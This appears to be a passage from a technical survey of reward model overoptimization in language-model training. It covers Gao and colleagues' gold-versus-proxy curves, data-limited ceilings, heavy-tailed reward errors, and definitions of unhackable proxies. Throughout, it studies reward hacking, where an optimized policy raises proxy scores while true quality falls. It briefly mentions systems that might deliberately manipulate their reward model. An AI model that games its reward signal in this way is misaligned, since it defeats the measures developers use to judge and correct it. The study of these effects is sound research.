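High scores come mostly from mediocre responses that errors happen to push up, because errors don't raise the scores of excellent responses. As the cutoff rises, the average true reward of the responses that pass it eventually climbs toward 1, because a response with a true reward near 1 needs a slightly smaller error to pass a very high cutoff. Kwa and colleagues state incorrectly that this average tends to zero, but their broader point still holds, since no cutoff raises the average without limit. A developer who knew how the errors arose would look for scores near 1.7, where the average true reward is 0.91.

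Training an ordinary reward model picks the single function that fits the comparisons best, so the model is not a posterior mean. The logistic loss does not pull scores toward the average for responses unlike the training data.

### The first measured curves

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure the decline systematically. Their true reward, which they call the gold reward, was the score from InstructGPT's reward model. That model labeled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of them. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy. With d = √KL, the gain in gold reward closely followed

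best-of-N: d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the reward model and the method. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve falls more gently, reaching zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted those for up to 60,000.

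Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but not the gold reward, so it acted like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their training settings.

They attribute α partly to the independent noise described above and β mainly to the reward model's failures on responses unlike its training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, a reward model may keep rewarding length even when it no longer helps.

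The formula can also be used to estimate how much fresh labels help. If the developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds, refitting the reward model before each, and α and β stay the same, the gain rises by βd log k. At the distance where the gain from a single round would have fallen back to zero, the gain from four rounds would be almost four times the single-round peak. Gao and colleagues derived the k-round result without testing it, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become very short.

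The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to results from methods such as DPO, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold reward. That curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

### A ceiling set by the number of comparisons

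Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, once there were more than about 2,000, but they found no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model. It has a large set of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. The developer has M comparisons and can move the policy at most K in KL divergence from a base policy that was chosen without regard to reward. The expected gain in true reward is then at most

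σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The proof bounds the gain in two separate ways. The first uses the KL budget. As in the derivation of DPO, expected reward minus a KL penalty can't exceed the logarithm of an average over the base policy. For any t > 0, this gives

t · gain ≤ K + log E_base[e^(t(R − μ))] ≤ K + t²σ²/2,

where R is the reward of the chosen response, μ is the mean reward, and the last step uses the normal distribution. Dividing by t and choosing t = √(2K)/σ gives a gain of at most σ√(2K).

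The second bound comes from the limited number of comparisons. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and on average at most 2pM of these suit the current prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The developer can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM normal draws, whose expected maximum exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

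With p = 0.001 and 300,000 comparisons, the ceiling is 3.6 standard deviations. A budget of K = 6.4, or about 1,600 samples for best-of-N, is enough to reach it. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the ceiling only to 4.2. Aouad and colleagues also construct a data set and a proxy that come within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling when K and the data are large, even with Bradley-Terry label noise.

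The proof explains why gains level off, but not why they fall. The ceiling stays flat as K grows. The proxy in the matching construction is a posterior mean, so optimizing it harder can't lower the expected true reward. Aouad and colleagues advise setting K near log(pM) and warn that a larger budget risks overoptimization. Their theorem supports this advice only by showing that a larger budget would bring no benefit. They base the warning on experiments with reward models that are not posterior means.

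For their own experiments, they used a public reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold reward and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-N reached for any N. For the smallest proxy, the curve a + b√log M explained 99.2 percent of the variance in this peak, compared with 80.3 percent for √M and 57.1 percent for M. This curve also fit well for the larger proxies (98.9 and 97.2 percent) and when they reweighted the sampled responses to imitate training with a KL penalty.

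These results show that returns to data diminish steeply, but they are weaker evidence for the exact formula. With the smallest proxy, log M without the square root explained 99.0 percent of the variance, and it fit slightly better than √log M once noise had changed a third of the labels. The two curves have nearly the same shape over this range, and each fit had two free parameters for ten data points. The difference between the fits was statistically significant only for the larger proxies.

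The experiments also differ from the theoretical model. Since the test prompts and their responses were new, every gain came from generalizing beyond the compared responses. The theory represents all such generalization with a single number, p. The gold rewards weren't normally distributed either, at least for the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, where low scores were more extreme than high ones.

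This study and the one by Gao and colleagues both use a model in place of people. That makes the true reward easy to measure, but it leaves out biases in people's judgments, such as a preference for flattery.

### Errors with heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty can fail completely if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme errors become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution.

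If a reward model's error exceeds t on one response in t³, a policy could copy the reference policy 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise give a response with an error above 10,000. This raises the expected proxy reward by at least about 10 points, but the KL divergence is only 0.02 because the policy so rarely departs from the reference. A policy that gives a response with an error above a million once in 100,000 times gains as much with a KL divergence of only 0.0003. No setting of β rules out such policies, and their true reward is about the same as the reference policy's if true rewards aren't heavy-tailed.

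If the error had an exponential tail, a response with an error above 10,000 would have a probability of e^(−10,000) under the reference policy. A policy that gave such a response one time in a thousand would have a KL divergence of about 10 from the reference policy, so the penalty would work as intended.

If the errors are both light-tailed and independent of the true reward, the KL penalty gives good results. The optimal policy reweights each response by e^((V + X)/β), where V is its true reward and X the error. This factors into e^(V/β) · e^(X/β). Because X is independent of V, the second factor doesn't change how often each level of V occurs, as long as the factor's average is finite. The policy therefore earns the same true reward as it would with a perfect reward model at the same β. Kwa and colleagues conclude that, if true rewards have no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises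 the expected true reward without limit.

They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B, scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, and the scores looked approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences with extremely high scores. The best one scored about 1.9 points above the average but was so improbable that using it 1 percent of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13 and raise the expected score by only 0.02. Their search couldn't cover all sequences, so more extreme scores may exist.

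Light tails don't prevent overoptimization when errors depend on quality. In the earlier example of fluent nonsense, all scores lay between 0 and 1, so no tail could be heavy, but best-of-N still failed. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence probably explains the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, although OpenAI's reward models may also have had heavier tails than the open ones. Clipping the scores would rule out the catastrophe that heavy tails can cause, but it would create problems in some applications. In a trading system, for instance, clipped rewards would penalize a ruinous loss no more than a large one.

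### Proxies that no policy change can exploit

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask for a guarantee that holds for any path an optimizer might take. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if the two rewards rank some two policies in opposite orders. If no such policies exist, the pair of rewards is unhackable, and raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward.

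In their example, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and each clean room is worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but only if the robot can't randomize. If it can, always cleaning just the attic gets a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic 90 percent of the time gets a lower proxy reward, 0.9, but a higher true reward, 1.9.

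Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If the available policies include every small variation on some randomized policy, an unhackable proxy is either constant or ranks all available policies exactly as the true reward does. This holds for a chatbot answering one prompt because expected reward is linear in the response probabilities. Unless a nonconstant proxy is a positive multiple of the true reward plus a constant, some small shift in those probabilities raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward.

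Even a proxy that ranks every response correctly can be hackable. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and proxy rewards of 2, 1.5 and 0. A policy that gives the best response 60 percent of the time and the worst 40 percent averages 1.2 on both measures. Switching to the middle response every time raises the proxy reward to 1.5 but lowers the true reward to 1.

But this proxy is quite safe to optimize. Its best policy always gives the best response, and any policy within 0.1 of the highest proxy reward is within 0.2 of the highest true reward. Skalse and colleagues show that reversals still occur among nearly optimal policies, but their definition counts a reversal however small it is. They acknowledge that this may be too strict. The definition also counts cases in which a policy with a low proxy reward has a very high true reward, though an optimizer would be unlikely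 to find such a policy.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that for any finite set of policies, some nontrivial unhackable proxy exists, meaning one that neither ranks all the policies equally nor ranks them exactly as the true reward does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that the theorem must exclude sets of policies whose behavior varies along a single line. The simplest such set has two policies. If the true reward ranks one above the other, a proxy can only match that ranking, reverse it or tie the two, so no nontrivial unhackable proxy exists. Even with the correction, the theorem doesn't show that a reward model fitted to comparisons will be unhackable.

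A guarantee that covers only two policies is weaker but more useful to a developer. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a proxy revised with feedback is unhackable on the set containing the reference policy and the policy that is optimal for the revised proxy. Switching from one of these policies to the other therefore can't raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking also uses the reference policy as its benchmark.

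### How many bits a safe objective needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a lower bound on how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain to be safe under extreme optimization. The agent in the paper's model knows its environment perfectly and maximizes a proxy that the designer fixed in advance. The proxy depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about.

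In the simplest version, a fraction s of outcomes are safe, and any given outcome is attainable with probability a. For the agent to reach a safe outcome with probability at least v, where v is greater than s, the proxy must contain at least

(1/a) · [v log₂(v/s) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − s))]

bits of information about the true reward. The expression in brackets is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome. The factor 1/a arises because that outcome may turn out to be unattainable. A designer who doesn't know the environment has to supply a long list of alternatives.

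If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, one in a million is attainable, and v is 0.9, the bound is 8.5 million bits. A comparison between two responses provides at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 8.5 million comparisons, about 28 times as many as Aouad and colleagues used. Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger numbers for a coding agent, whose outcomes are long histories of prompts, data and logs.

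The bound depends heavily on the prior over rewards. This prior treats the rewards of different outcomes as independent, so learning that one outcome is terrible reveals nothing about a nearly identical one. If the true reward were instead a weighted sum of 20 known features, specifying the weights to 10 bits each would take 200 bits.

Marklund and colleagues also consider outcomes that fall into known groups, with the same reward throughout each group and independent rewards across groups. The bound then depends on how often the agent can reach at least one outcome in a group. They assume that the outcomes in a group are all attainable or all unattainable together, which leaves the factor 1/a unchanged. But if a group contains a million outcomes, each independently attainable with a probability of one in a million, the agent can reach at least one of them 63 percent of the time, and the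 bound falls from 8.5 million bits to 13. Independent attainability seems more realistic for familiar tasks, since an agent that can't produce one exact sequence of log entries can usually produce another that is just as good.

The model also assumes that the agent doesn't use its knowledge of the environment to infer what people value. Policies chosen without any knowledge are fairly safe in this model (an untrained robot, for example, falls over and does no harm), while optimizing an arbitrary objective is disastrous. The outcomes of ordinary behavior are therefore evidence about what people value. The agent knows these outcomes but can't use them as evidence, because its objective was fixed beforehand. This is why the posterior-mean argument requires that the optimizer have no further information about rewards. An agent that maximized expected true reward given everything it knew, including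 the environment, would do at least as well on average as any policy chosen without that knowledge.

Revising the objective would also weaken the bound, because once the environment is known, the designer no longer needs a plan for every environment. In the numerical example, where one in every thousand attainable outcomes is safe, about 10 bits are enough to specify a safe one. Marklund and colleagues therefore propose that agents ask questions and receive feedback while working, so that they keep learning what people want. This works only if people recognize a bad plan before the agent carries it out and the agent accepts their correction.

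The last assumption is unlimited optimization. Marklund and colleagues prove that, for any positive number of bits, some proxy and some level of optimization pressure improve on the best uninformed policy, unless the uninformed policies tied for best all turn out equally good. The proof uses a proxy that is mostly independent noise and shows that the first small step of optimization helps. It doesn't show how far a developer can safely optimize against a given reward model.

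Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the point of decline in advance, so developers of general-purpose systems should accept a limit on optimization. Gao and colleagues did predict the peak for reward models of different sizes, but they had a gold reward they could query at will. They also caution that their curves may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate the reward model. Without a gold reward, a developer can collect new human ratings during training and stop when the ratings begin to fall. This detects the decline only after it has begun, and only if the raters can tell that the responses have become worse.
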